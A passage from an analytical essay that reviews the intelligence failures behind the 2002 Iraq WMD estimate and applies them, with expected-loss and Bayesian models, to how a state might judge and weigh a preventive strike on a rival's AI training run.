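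On 9 September 2002, with Congress debating war, Senator Richard Durbin asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint assessment. The agencies had never produced one devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report. Such estimates usually take several months, but the agencies wrote this one, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), in about three weeks. Congress authorised the use of force soon afterwards.

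The agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They also stated, with moderate confidence, that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb by 2007 to 2009. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country from May 2003 to September 2004 and found no weapons stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* gives the fullest account of how the agencies reached their conclusions. It is a chapter of the 2005 report by a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator.

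### The aluminium tubes

One way to make uranium for a bomb is to spin uranium gas at high speed in thousands of tube-shaped machines called centrifuges. In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 81-millimetre-wide tubes of high-strength aluminium alloy, and they obtained samples when officials abroad seized a shipment. The CIA concluded that the tubes were most likely for centrifuges, while Iraq said they were for rockets.

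The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, also thought the tubes were more likely meant for rockets. Its laboratory at Oak Ridge found that centrifuges made from the tubes could enrich uranium, but so inefficiently that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make enough for one bomb a year. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, and noted that Iraq had made unusually little effort to hide its purchases. The CIA relied instead on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose analysts called the tubes a poor choice for rockets.

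Those analysts had not looked up the rocket. In 1996 Iraq had declared to international inspectors an 81-millimetre rocket, the Nasser 81, whose body had the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions as the tubes, including wall thickness. The Energy Department had circulated the details in August 2001. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications for the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. Analysts also cited the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of how badly Iraq wanted them, but an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for tubes made to looser specifications.

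In the estimate, most agencies called Iraq's purchases "compelling evidence" of a revived enrichment effort. This majority was weaker than it looked, because the agencies disagreed about the main evidence. Without the tubes, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department dismissed the tubes as evidence but accepted the conclusion because of other purchases and reports that Iraq was seeking African uranium. The phrase "most agencies" hid this disagreement from readers.

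The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had stopped its enrichment work in 1991 and wanted the tubes for rockets. The CIA had been struck that the tubes had to be made more precisely than a simple rocket seemed to need. The Group suggested that some Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications because their demanding chief wanted quick results and they had no time to find out why the rockets were inaccurate. A CIA analyst could hardly have guessed this, but checking the tubes against the known rocket would have taken an afternoon. The WMD Commission judged that a fair reading of the evidence would have favoured rockets.

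### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The claim about biological weapons rested mainly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. He said Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on vehicles, which inspectors would never find. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports of what he had told German intelligence. The Germans would not let American officers question him.

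Before Curveball's reports arrived, the agencies had written that Iraq could have biological weapons. In the 2002 estimate, they wrote that Iraq had them. They cited several sources for the mobile laboratories, but the three besides Curveball had supplied one report each. One of the three had come through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The DIA declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, so analysts kept using it. Another of the three took back his story in 2003.

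Doubts about Curveball had begun early. An American who met him in May 2000 reported that he seemed hungover and spoke excellent English, although his German handlers had said he spoke none. Satellite images of one site showed a wall across the route he said the laboratories used to leave it. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to mislead anyone studying the images.

In the autumn of 2002 a German intelligence official told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he could not imagine that the whole case rested on one source. In December, officers from his division argued against relying on Curveball, but a biological weapons analyst defended him because his account was detailed, technically accurate and consistent with another source. On 5 February 2003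 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented Curveball's account to the UN Security Council. The CIA's director and deputy director later said that nobody had warned them that Curveball might be lying. The WMD Commission was confident that some of the doubts had reached the deputy, but found no evidence that anyone had told Powell.

Investigators in Iraq found that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. He was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at a fatal accident there. The CIA did not question him until March 2004 and withdrew his reports two months later. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up. The detail in his account had persuaded analysts, and American contractors had confirmed that the design he described would work, but a competent engineer can describe a workable laboratory that nobody has built.

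### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA reports that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a concentrate made from uranium ore. The agencies mentioned this in the body of the estimate but said they could not confirm it, and they left it out of their key judgments. The State Department's analysts called the claims that Iraq was trying to buy uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The agencies wrote more cautiously about this claim than about the other three.

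On 28 January 2003 President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Saddam had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. By then, American officials had held copies of a supposed contract for the sale for more than three months, since an Italian journalist gave them to the US embassy in Rome. The State Department's analysts doubted almost at once that they were genuine, but the CIA did not examine them. When the IAEA received copies, its staff quickly saw that they were forgeries. One document referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

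British officials have never fully withdrawn their claim that Iraq sought uranium. Lord Butler, who led a British review of the intelligence in 2004, considered it well founded because it rested on separate evidence about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999, not the forgeries. Niger's former prime minister told an American envoy that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" that year, which he took to mean uranium. The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991, and it found one document showing that an Iraqi embassy had turned down an offer of uranium in 2001.

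### Chemical stocks

The agencies wrote that Iraq probably had at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents and possibly as much as 500, "much of it added in the last year". They admitted in the same sentence that they had little specific information. They based the figures largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old weapons and materials, and on estimates of what it could make with the unaccounted-for materials. Their belief that Iraq was producing new agents came mostly from satellite images of lorries.

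Analysts knew that a distinctive type of tanker, the Samarra truck, had accompanied chemical weapons in the 1980s. From March 2002 they saw such trucks at about 11 ammunition depots and other suspect sites. They inferred that the trucks were accompanying chemical munitions, that so many shipments meant the army already had the munitions, and that Iraq must therefore have made them recently.

Later analysis of a key depot found ordinary maintenance and supply work, and the WMD Commission suggested that the trucks might have carried water or been kept there in case of fire. The apparent increase in traffic was also doubtful. American satellites had begun photographing suspect sites more often in March 2002, and imagery collection on Iraq's weapons programmes more than doubled in this period. Nobody knew how many tankers normally came and went at depots the satellites had seldom photographed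 before. The analysts were not fully aware that collection had increased, and may have mistaken more frequent photographs for more Iraqi activity.

Analysts made allowances for bad sources. When one defector said that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon, they recognised the claim as absurd but used other parts of his account. Another source reported that a castor-oil factory could be used to make the nerve agent sarin. Castor beans yield a different poison, ricin, so analysts took him to mean that the plant could make both. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The only chemical weapons the group found were left over from before then.

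### The errors behind the claims

The agencies were right that Iraq's missiles could fly farther than the 150 kilometres the UN allowed. The WMD Commission suggested that missiles were easier to judge because technical instruments could observe them from outside the country, whereas judging intentions depended on spies and intercepted conversations. The agencies also correctly judged that Iraq's small drones could carry germ weapons, but wrongly judged that this was probably their purpose. One model was for reconnaissance and the other for electronic warfare. The agencies took an apparent attempt to buy mapping software of the United States as a strong sign that Iraq was considering attacks there, but the software was part of a package sold with the autopilots. In much the same way, a training run's size is easier to judge than its purpose.

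The most basic of the agencies' recurring errors was what Senate investigators and the WMD Commission called "layering", building one judgement on another without passing on the doubt in each. If each of the three steps in the tanker truck argument had an 80 percent chance of being correct, given that the one before it was, the conclusion would have had only about a 51 percent chance of being right. Analysts also lost track of doubt when a judgement about one kind of weapon influenced a judgement about another. Some chemical weapons analysts had begun to think that Iraq had little left, until Curveball's story about biological weapons persuaded them that it was hiding everything. One told the WMD Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on" the confidence about biological ones.

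The agencies also counted one source as several. The president's daily briefing kept returning to the same subjects, so repeated reports from a single informant felt like a growing body of evidence. Stuart Cohen, who was acting chairman of the National Intelligence Council when it approved the estimate, later wrote in a statement reproduced by ProCon that the agencies had been on "solid ground", and stressed that other countries' services had reached essentially the same conclusions. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the services had been exchanging reports without always revealing their sources.

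Analysts treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment. In effect, Iraq had to prove that it had no weapons. A CIA memorandum stated that UN inspectors' years of fruitless searches for weapons "indicate they are well hidden". Webster's suspicion about Beijing Military City has the same weakness.

The agencies also never properly tested the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons, and in twelve years they did not produce a single paper on it. Before the war, several human sources told them he had none, and one said Iraq could never admit this because doing so would be suicide in the Middle East. Intelligence officers tended to treat such reports as disinformation.

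The public version of the estimate left out caveats that were in the secret one. The secret estimate opened with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The first sentence of the public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), which followed days later, states as fact that Iraq had continued them. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks everything in the released key judgments that was missing from the public text. The White House had asked for a public paper in May, before any secret estimate existed, and drafters later dropped phrases such as "we assess" while trying to make the two documents match. The public version mentioned the dispute over the tubes, but its most striking sentence, which the British Iraq Inquiry quotes in its 2016 report, began with the claim that all intelligence experts agreed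 that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons.

The same thing happened in Britain. Butler criticised the government's September 2002 dossier for leaving out warnings about the limits of the intelligence, and the Iraq Inquiry, led by Sir John Chilcot, concluded that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. Americans could not easily check the estimate for themselves. Even in June 2004, the copy the CIA released had text on only 14 of its 93 pages, according to the National Security Archive (2004), and nearly all of that text was already public.

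Even readers with full access could be misled. Some analysts had leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face these weapons, and the estimate did not explain this. A commander may reasonably prepare for a threat that is only 30 percent likely, but a reader who mistakes that caution for a finding will think the threat is probable and may then add another margin of safety.

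### Why Saddam Hussein left doubt standing

Saddam could have removed much of the doubt, and he wanted sanctions lifted. In *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of its 2004 report, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that this was his main goal from 1991 to 2003. He wanted to keep the knowledge needed to rebuild his weapons afterwards, chiefly because he feared Iran.

Saddam Hussein's first moves left him unable to prove that he had disarmed. He had planned to hide part of his arsenal from the inspectors, but they were more thorough than he expected, and in the summer of 1991 he secretly had the hidden weapons destroyed. According to War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap*, he kept no records that could have shown this to the inspectors. Iraq's further disclosures after Kamil's defection in 1995 mostly convinced the inspectors that it had been lying and probably still was. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer,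 2020) argues that both further revelations and continued denial made the lifting of sanctions less likely.

Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group in its final months, believed that Saddam also kept others guessing on purpose. According to RFE/RL, Duelfer's inspectors found a strategy of deliberate ambiguity meant mainly to deter Iran. Saddam later told an FBI interviewer that he had let the world believe in the weapons because he feared looking weak to Iran, according to a *Washington Post* article quoted in the Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD*. He also insisted that Iraq had told everyone it had destroyed them, which was true. Saddam's account of his own motives, given in custody, is not the best evidence. Braut-Hegghammer's explanation does not depend on it, because officials who feared Saddam could make the regime look guilty without any plan. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's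 Dilemma*, an announcement of a seminar she gave, notes that officials acted as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered them in August 1995 to cooperate fully.

Perhaps six or seven senior officials knew that Saddam had halted his programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and Iraq's own generals were not among them. When he told his commanders in late 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, they were surprised, and some still expected chemical weapons to appear if the Americans reached Baghdad. An American spy among those generals could have reported in good faith that Iraq had them.

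### Jervis on plausibility and confidence

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, thought the inquiries had been too quick to infer bad reasoning from a bad result. In his 2010 book *Why Intelligence Fails*, he argued that the agencies' conclusion was more plausible than any alternative given the evidence available at the time. Even opponents of the war had no better explanation of why Saddam would put up with years of sanctions to protect weapons he did not have, and anyone who had proposed the true explanation in 2002 would have been guessing.

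Jervis also defended a habit the inquiries had criticised, interpreting ambiguous evidence in light of existing beliefs. Scientists and juries do this too, and nobody could make sense of an intercepted order for tubes otherwise. The analysts' mistake was to then count such evidence as independent support for the belief that had shaped their interpretation. He thought more careful work would have made them less certain but not led them to the opposite conclusion.

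Suppose, using invented numbers, that Iraq's history alone justified a 70 percent chance that it had kept some banned weapons, and that each credible and independent report triples the odds. Four such reports raise the chance to more than 99 percent. If one man supplied everything of value in four reports, the chance rises only to 88 percent, and if he was lying, it should go back to 70 percent. Careful analysts would still have said that Iraq probably had the weapons, but their readers would have known that this judgement rested mostly on Iraq's past behaviour, with little fresh evidence.

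The WMD Commission partly agreed. It did not blame the agencies for suspecting Iraq, and thought suspicion was in some ways the only sensible view of its chemical weapons, but it faulted them for treating that suspicion as a near certainty and for not admitting how little they knew. Jervis's defence is strongest on the chemical and biological stocks, where the truth was hidden and strange. It is weaker on the aluminium tubes, because the government already had documents containing the answer.

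The State Department's dissent on the nuclear programme shows what a better-calibrated estimate could have looked like. Its analysts believed that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and allowed that he might be pursuing them in earnest, but they found the evidence inadequate to conclude that he was. They therefore refused to predict when he might have a bomb. They were not especially prescient about Saddam, but they claimed only what their evidence supported.

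### The dispute over political pressure

The official inquiries did not find that the White House had pushed the agencies towards the answer it wanted, which critics of the war had suspected. The WMD Commission questioned the analysts closely, and all of them said that political pressure had never made them change a judgement. The CIA's ombudsman reached a similar conclusion. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce analysts, and its members approved the findings unanimously, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report* (2004). Butler found no deliberate distortion in Britain.

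The agencies began raising their estimate of Iraq's biological weapons in 2000, when Bill Clinton was still president, and foreign intelligence services with no wish to please George W. Bush also suspected that Iraq had kept banned weapons. This is some evidence against the view that political pressure caused the error. But the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the large shift from earlier estimates to the October 2002 one "suggests, but does not prove" that analysts had begun to come under undue influence.

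Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, argued in a 2006 *Foreign Affairs* essay that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. He thought that asking analysts whether anyone had pressured them would reveal only the crudest kind of pressure, which is rare and seldom works. Subtler pressure comes from the questions officials ask. Analysts know which answers will please officials, and if officials keep asking for evidence of Iraqi weapons and seldom ask for evidence that Iraq had none, analysts will produce a great deal about weapons and little about anything else.

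Some of the WMD Commission's own findings support Pillar. The commission noted that an official with a strong interest in one topic could generate many briefings about it, and that the number of briefings made the topic seem more important to others. An Energy Department analyst conceded that his department had not wanted to deny that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme just before a war. The intelligence officer who held Pillar's post told the commission about a "zeitgeist" shaped by the growing belief that war was inevitable, though he also said he didn't see how analysts could have reached a different conclusion from the intelligence they had.

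The two sides were partly answering different questions. The inquiries provide strong evidence that nobody ordered analysts to change their findings, but poor evidence against the influence Pillar described, because people affected by it might not notice. The commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, although the Senate committee examined this in 2008. It found that officials' statements about weapons had mostly matched what the agencies told them, though they left out the disagreements. It also found that the intelligence had not supported their claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Jervis's position fits this record best. He doubted that politics had caused the mistaken belief, but thought the atmosphere had discouraged second thoughts and encouraged too much certainty.

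A better estimate might not have prevented the war. According to *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), scholars are still divided over whether the main motive was fear of Iraqi weapons and terrorist links or a desire to preserve and extend American dominance. If it was dominance, officials needed the estimate mostly to persuade Congress and the public, and a more doubtful one would have made that harder without changing the officials' minds.

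### The same errors with a training run

Each error of 2002 could spoil a judgement about a foreign training run.

| Error in 2002 | Judgement at risk | How it could happen again |
|---|---|---|
| Building one assumption on another | Size | Analysts treat the chip count as settled, then assume that the whole site is working on one model |
| Counting one source as several | Size | Two estimates of smuggled chips seem to confirm each other, although both draw on the same earlier model |
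| Mistaking more observation for more activity | Size | Satellites begin to search Belmark more closely, and the newly found sites look like a building boom |
| Treating missing evidence as concealment | Purpose | Finding no chips at a military complex becomes a sign of how well the army hides them |
| Not testing the opposite hypothesis | Purpose | Nobody asks what a secretive but ordinary company's site would look like |
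| Losing caveats | Danger | A model's high score on a written virology test reaches ministers as "it can help amateurs make viruses" |

The Iraq case differs from a foreign AI training run in several ways, some of which make the AI case harder. Iraq's tubes matched a known rocket to the millimetre, so better technical work could have settled their purpose, whereas GPUs are equally suited to a coding assistant and a cyberweapon. Saddam and a few of his officials also knew the truth about his weapons, and a well-placed spy might have learned it, but even the people training an unfinished model are uncertain of its abilities.

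Analysts assessing a foreign training run would also have less time. The intelligence agencies had more than a decade to correct their picture of Iraq before they wrote the estimate in three hurried weeks, but a training run may be over in three months.

In other respects AI analysts are better off. Data centres plainly exist, so an attacker is unlikely to strike a site that holds no computers. Most countries with large AI industries have no record like Saddam's of using banned weapons and hiding them from inspectors, so analysts have less reason to start from suspicion. They can also check their forecasts, because companies release new models every few months and outsiders can test many of them. Those who studied Iraq between 1998 and 2002 had almost no such feedback. An agency that kept an honest record of its predictions about public models would learn how often it was wrong about them,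 though it would learn less about its accuracy on secret ones.

Americans learned that the estimate was wrong because their army occupied Iraq and the Survey Group could question scientists, read files and inspect the suspected sites. A state that bombed a data centre would have no such access, and the ruins would not show what the unfinished model could have done, so the state might never find out if it had destroyed a harmless run.

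## How sure a state must be before force pays

Suppose Arland's analysts avoid every error of 2002 and report a 30 percent chance that a Belmark training run will produce a model able to wreck Arland's power grid. Arland's ministers still face a hard decision about whether 30 percent is enough to justify bombing.

### The break-even probability

Economists approach such choices by comparing expected losses, multiplying each possible loss by its probability. Let p be the probability that the run is dangerous and s the chance that a strike would stop it. L is the loss Arland would suffer from a dangerous model, and C is the total harm from striking, including retaliation, lost trade and deaths. L and C must be in the same unit, but the choice of unit does not matter.

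If Arland holds back, it expects to lose p × L. If it strikes, it loses C for certain, and also loses L if the run was dangerous and the strike failed, so it expects to lose C + p × (1 − s) × L. Striking is therefore better when p × s × L is greater than C, which means p must be greater than C / (s × L). With C = 10, s = 0.5 and L = 100, the break-even probability is 0.2, so a 30 percent chance that the run is dangerous would be enough.

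The next table keeps C at 10 and changes the other two numbers.

| Loss avoided (L) | Break-even p if half of strikes work | Break-even p if one strike in ten works |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | Striking never pays |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

If L, the harm the model could do, is 20, Arland should strike only when it is certain that the dangerous run exists, but if L is 1,000, a 2 percent chance is enough. A tenfold error about that harm therefore distorts the decision as much as a tenfold error about the probability that the run exists. Intelligence agencies are better equipped to investigate whether the run exists than how much harm the model could do.

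Analysts disagree widely about L. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first state to build AGI would gain the complete dominance that many strategists fear. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence. Governments can also assign different values to L for the same run. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will scale to superintelligence, so Beijing might tolerate an American run that Washington would not tolerate in China.

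A state can also lower L by preparing for the harm, as Frelinger and Mueller recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). If Arland hardened its grid and cut L from 100 to 40, its break-even probability would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, so it would need to be much surer about Belmark before force was worthwhile.

The chance of success, s, depends on what a strike is supposed to stop. Bombing one building may end one run, but a country with many data centres can start again elsewhere. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage has a lower s, but it may have a much lower C. If a cyberattack has a C of 1 and an s of 0.1, the break-even probability with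 L = 100 is 0.1, half that of the air strike. This is one reason to expect sabotage before bombing, although Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme.

The formula also uses the same C for striking a harmless run as for striking a dangerous one. This probably understates the harm to the attacker of a mistaken strike, since the weak case against al-Shifa seems to have made later American governments more reluctant to use force. If C is 20 for a harmless run and 10 for a dangerous one, the break-even probability in the main example rises from 0.2 to about 0.33.

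### What each new clue is worth

Bayes' rule is the correct way to update a probability on new evidence. Before looking at a site, Arland's analysts think 5 percent of runs like this one are dangerous. An indicator, such as a contract with the defence ministry, appears in 80 percent of dangerous runs and 20 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100 runs, 5 are dangerous, and 4 of those show the indicator. Of the 95 harmless runs, 19 also show it. A run with the indicator therefore has a 4 in 23 chance of being dangerous, or about 17 percent, which is just below the break-even point of 20 percent.

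A second indicator of the same quality raises the probability to about 46 percent if it is independent of the first, meaning that harmless runs that show one are no more likely than other harmless runs to show the other. If the second report comes from the same source, it adds nothing and the probability stays at 17 percent. American analysts mistakenly treated such reports as independent in the case of Curveball. Cases in between are common. If there is an even chance that the second report repeats the first, the probability rises only to 24 percent, and the case for bombing then depends on whether the two informants have talked to each other.

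The starting figure of 5 percent is a guess. Given the same two independent indicators and correct reasoning, an analyst who started at 1 percent would end at 14 percent and advise against a strike, while one who started at 10 percent would end at 64 percent and advise in favour. Friedman, in *War and Chance*, calls this the central difficulty of assessing uncertainty in international politics, because the most important judgements tend to be the most subjective. He thinks officials should state their probabilities anyway, which at least lets a minister see when two advisers disagree about the starting point rather than the evidence.

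A strike can pass the test even if its target is probably harmless. With a break-even probability of 0.2, a government that follows the formula will accept up to four false alarms for every dangerous run it attacks. If Arland bombed every site that showed both indicators, slightly more than half of its targets would be harmless. Its ministers might then be unable to justify the overall record to anyone else, even if they could defend each decision.

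### The one percent doctrine

Dick Cheney, the American vice-president, is supposed to have rejected this kind of weighing in November 2001, after American officials learned that a Pakistani nuclear scientist named Mahmood had met al-Qaeda's leaders. Mahmood's organisation had reportedly offered to help Libya build nuclear weapons. The journalist Ron Suskind described the briefing in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine* and read the passage aloud in a PBS interview of the same name. If there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". In the fuller quotation in the London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he added that it was not about analysis or "finding a preponderance of evidence".

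Cheney was speaking about one case, but the doctrine soon took a more general form. In *Who's Counting* (2006), written for ABC News, the mathematician John Allen Paulos relayed Suskind's summary that officials should act as if any "unimaginable" event with a 1 percent chance were certain. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) observes that the government obviously had not treated every 1 percent threat as certain. It could not have, because there were too many.

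Treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty is a bad rule for deciding when to bomb. With C = 10 and s = 0.5, striking a run that has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous is worthwhile only if L is more than 2,000, or 200 times the cost of the strike. Treating the danger as certain would justify a strike whenever L is more than 20. If Arland followed that rule for 100 such runs, each with an L of 100, the strikes would cost 1,000 units and prevent an expected loss of 50.

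The doctrine makes much more sense when the response has only minor drawbacks. In 2001 the United States sent the director of the CIA to Pakistan, and the Pakistani authorities questioned the scientists. If the drawbacks of such an inquiry amount to 0.1 and it has an even chance of stopping a plot with an L of 100, it is worth making when the probability of a plot is above one in 500. Cheney's instinct was sound for that response, and a state with weak evidence about a training run could follow it by asking questions or paying for better intelligence, but it doesn't support a missile strike.

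The formula faces a more serious difficulty if a badly designed superintelligence could kill everyone, as some people believe. If L is 1,000,000, the formula justifies a strike at a probability of one in 50,000. No analyst can tell one chance in 50,000 from one in five million, so almost any large run would qualify, including Arland's own. Philosophers call a related puzzle Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger gets money from a passer-by by promising a reward so large that even a minute chance the stranger is honest seems to make paying worthwhile.

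Part of the answer is that C can be enormous too. Suppose L is 1,000 and the break-even probability would normally be 0.02, but the strike carries a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that would cost 2,000. This adds 100 to C and raises the break-even probability to 0.22. If L is the loss from extinction, adding 100 to C makes little difference, but a strike can also make extinction more likely, because Belmark might rebuild in secret and rush through its safety tests. One chance in 50,000 that a strike leads to extinction in this way counts as heavily against striking as the same chance that the run causes extinction counts in favour. When both probabilities are guesses, a person using the formula can get whichever answer they prefer by adjusting them.

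A government could protect itself from such arguments by refusing to use force when its analysts cannot reliably distinguish the probability of a threat from zero. It would then sometimes hold back when the threat was real. If the target is a nuclear-armed country, that seems a better mistake than striking over a threat that doesn't exist, since less drastic responses remain available.

### Waiting for better evidence

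Arland can strike now, or wait a month for another independent indicator and strike only if it appears. With a 30 percent chance that the run is dangerous, striking now has an expected gain of 5 (0.3 × 50 − 10). There is a 38 percent chance that the indicator will appear. If it does, the probability that the run is dangerous rises to 63 percent, and a strike has an expected gain of about 21.6. If it does not, the probability falls below 10 percent, and Arland avoids an attack that would probably be pointless. Waiting therefore has an expected gain of 8.2, compared with 5 for striking now.

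This assumes that a strike will work as well in a month as it does now. If Belmark has more than a 27 percent chance of finishing the run and copying the model elsewhere in that time, Arland does better to strike immediately. Doubt about the run's size makes that chance hard to estimate, because a run that analysts expect to last ninety days will take only forty-five if it uses twice as many chips as they think. Belmark could also copy a half-trained model to another site and continue there, so a strike's chance of success falls throughout the run.

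Waiting for evidence has no value if the evidence could not change the decision. If Arland put the probability of danger above 50 percent, it would still be above 20 percent without the indicator, and Arland would strike anyway. Governments that say they are waiting for more intelligence should be able to name a finding that would make them call off the attack. Few people in Washington could have named one for Iraq, where inspectors searched hundreds of sites in the winter of 2002–03 without finding weapons stockpiles.

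Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, studied the same choice over a longer period. In their model, one state may work on a bomb while another sees its efforts and progress only imperfectly. If the two cannot agree on a deal, the observer waits until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Because progress and discovery both depend partly on chance, the observer sometimes waits too long and is surprised by a bomb, and sometimes attacks a programme that was not close to success.

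Waiting until the last safe moment is harder with AI because nobody knows what "imminent" looks like, so an observer may not recognise that moment. A bomb programme, by contrast, has to accumulate a roughly known amount of uranium or plutonium. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold at which to attack an AI programme and doubts that intelligence would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. CNAS divides the competition into four phases, including one in which a single country is "on the cusp of AGI", but warns that the phases may blur together.

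### When a rival can arm in secret

The example so far assumes that Belmark's run is either dangerous or harmless, and that Belmark doesn't react to what Arland might do. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models the choices of both sides. A rising state can pay to arm itself, which will make it stronger later. A declining state may or may not detect the arming, and can start a preventive war before the new strength arrives. If the declining state would always detect arming, there is no war, because the rising state knows that arming would bring an attack and so doesn't arm.

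When arming can stay hidden, neither side can safely follow a fixed policy. If Belmark never armed, Arland would never attack, and Belmark could then arm without risk. If Belmark always armed, Arland would always attack, and Belmark would have wasted its money. In the model's equilibrium, both sides are unpredictable. Belmark arms some of the time, and Arland sometimes attacks even though it has detected nothing.

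Debs and Monteiro give formulas for how often this leads to war and how many of the wars are mistaken. The following table uses invented numbers. Belmark loses 20 by arming and, if it succeeds, takes 50 from Arland. Arland loses 10 by fighting a preventive war, which always works. Arland therefore breaks even on a preventive war when it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Belmark is secretly arming.

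| Chance of detecting arming | How often Belmark arms | How often Arland attacks | Share of attacks made by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26% | 47% | 67% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 40% |
| 60% or more | Never | Never | None |

In 150 confrontations of the kind the middle row describes, Belmark arms in 50 on average. Arland detects and attacks 25 of these programmes. In the other 125 confrontations it sees nothing but attacks a fifth of the time, hitting a hidden programme 5 times and attacking 20 times when Belmark isn't arming. So 20 of Arland's 50 attacks are mistakes, even though its detectors never give a false alarm and its leaders never miscalculate.

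Once Arland can detect 60 percent of arming, Belmark no longer finds it worthwhile to arm, so Arland has no reason to attack and the mistaken attacks stop. If detection stays at 50 percent but Arland's losses from war fall from 10 to 5, the share of its attacks that are mistaken rises from 40 to 60 percent. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to target states that are not arming.

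One explanation of the 2003 invasion of Iraq is that the United States could not rule out a hidden weapons programme and was so much stronger than Iraq that it expected war to cost little. This explanation does not require irrational leaders or even especially bad analysts. It fits the facts reasonably well, but it does little to explain the agencies' failure to look up an Iraqi rocket. It also depends on the expected cost of the war, which officials badly underestimated. In late 2002 the White House budget director suggested $50–60 billion, and the eventual direct cost to the United States was more than ten times as high. If the forecast cost justified war at a 5 percent probability of a weapons programme, the actual cost would have required a probability above 50 percent.

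A reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that weapons inspections help by making secret arming more expensive. In the example, raising Belmark's cost of arming from 20 to 25 would stop it from arming even if Arland still detected only half of attempts. Inspectors could therefore keep the peace without finding anything, by forcing a cheating state to build in awkward and expensive ways.

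This result is harder to achieve with a training run than with a bomb programme. In the model, better detection deters because a state that Arland catches has wasted what it spent on arming. But Belmark's firm expects its run to make money, so "arming" may have no net cost, or may even be profitable. Arland would have to make the firm or its government lose something else, such as the data centre itself, and it would be threatening a firm that might not be making a weapon at all.

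*Peaceful Uncertainty* criticises the usual assumption that states know in advance how much the balance of power will shift. In its model, states estimate the shift from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. Wars over shifting power still happen, but less often than standard models predict. Doubt about how much stronger a rival will become can therefore prevent wars, even though doubt about whether it is secretly arming can cause them. AI creates both kinds of doubt, and the combined danger depends partly on whether leaders judge AI from experience or from forecasts of a sudden breakthrough.

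### The "suicide region" of an AI race

Belmark's model might also endanger everyone, Belmark included. David Tan, a finance scholar, argues that even this shared danger may not make the two countries careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), he models two states racing to deploy AGI. By "preemption" he means deploying first, not attacking the other side.

Let V be the value of controlling a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the loss each country suffers if it is not, and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes the whole prize, the two payoffs are:

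Country that deploys first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Country that waits: −(1 − π)D

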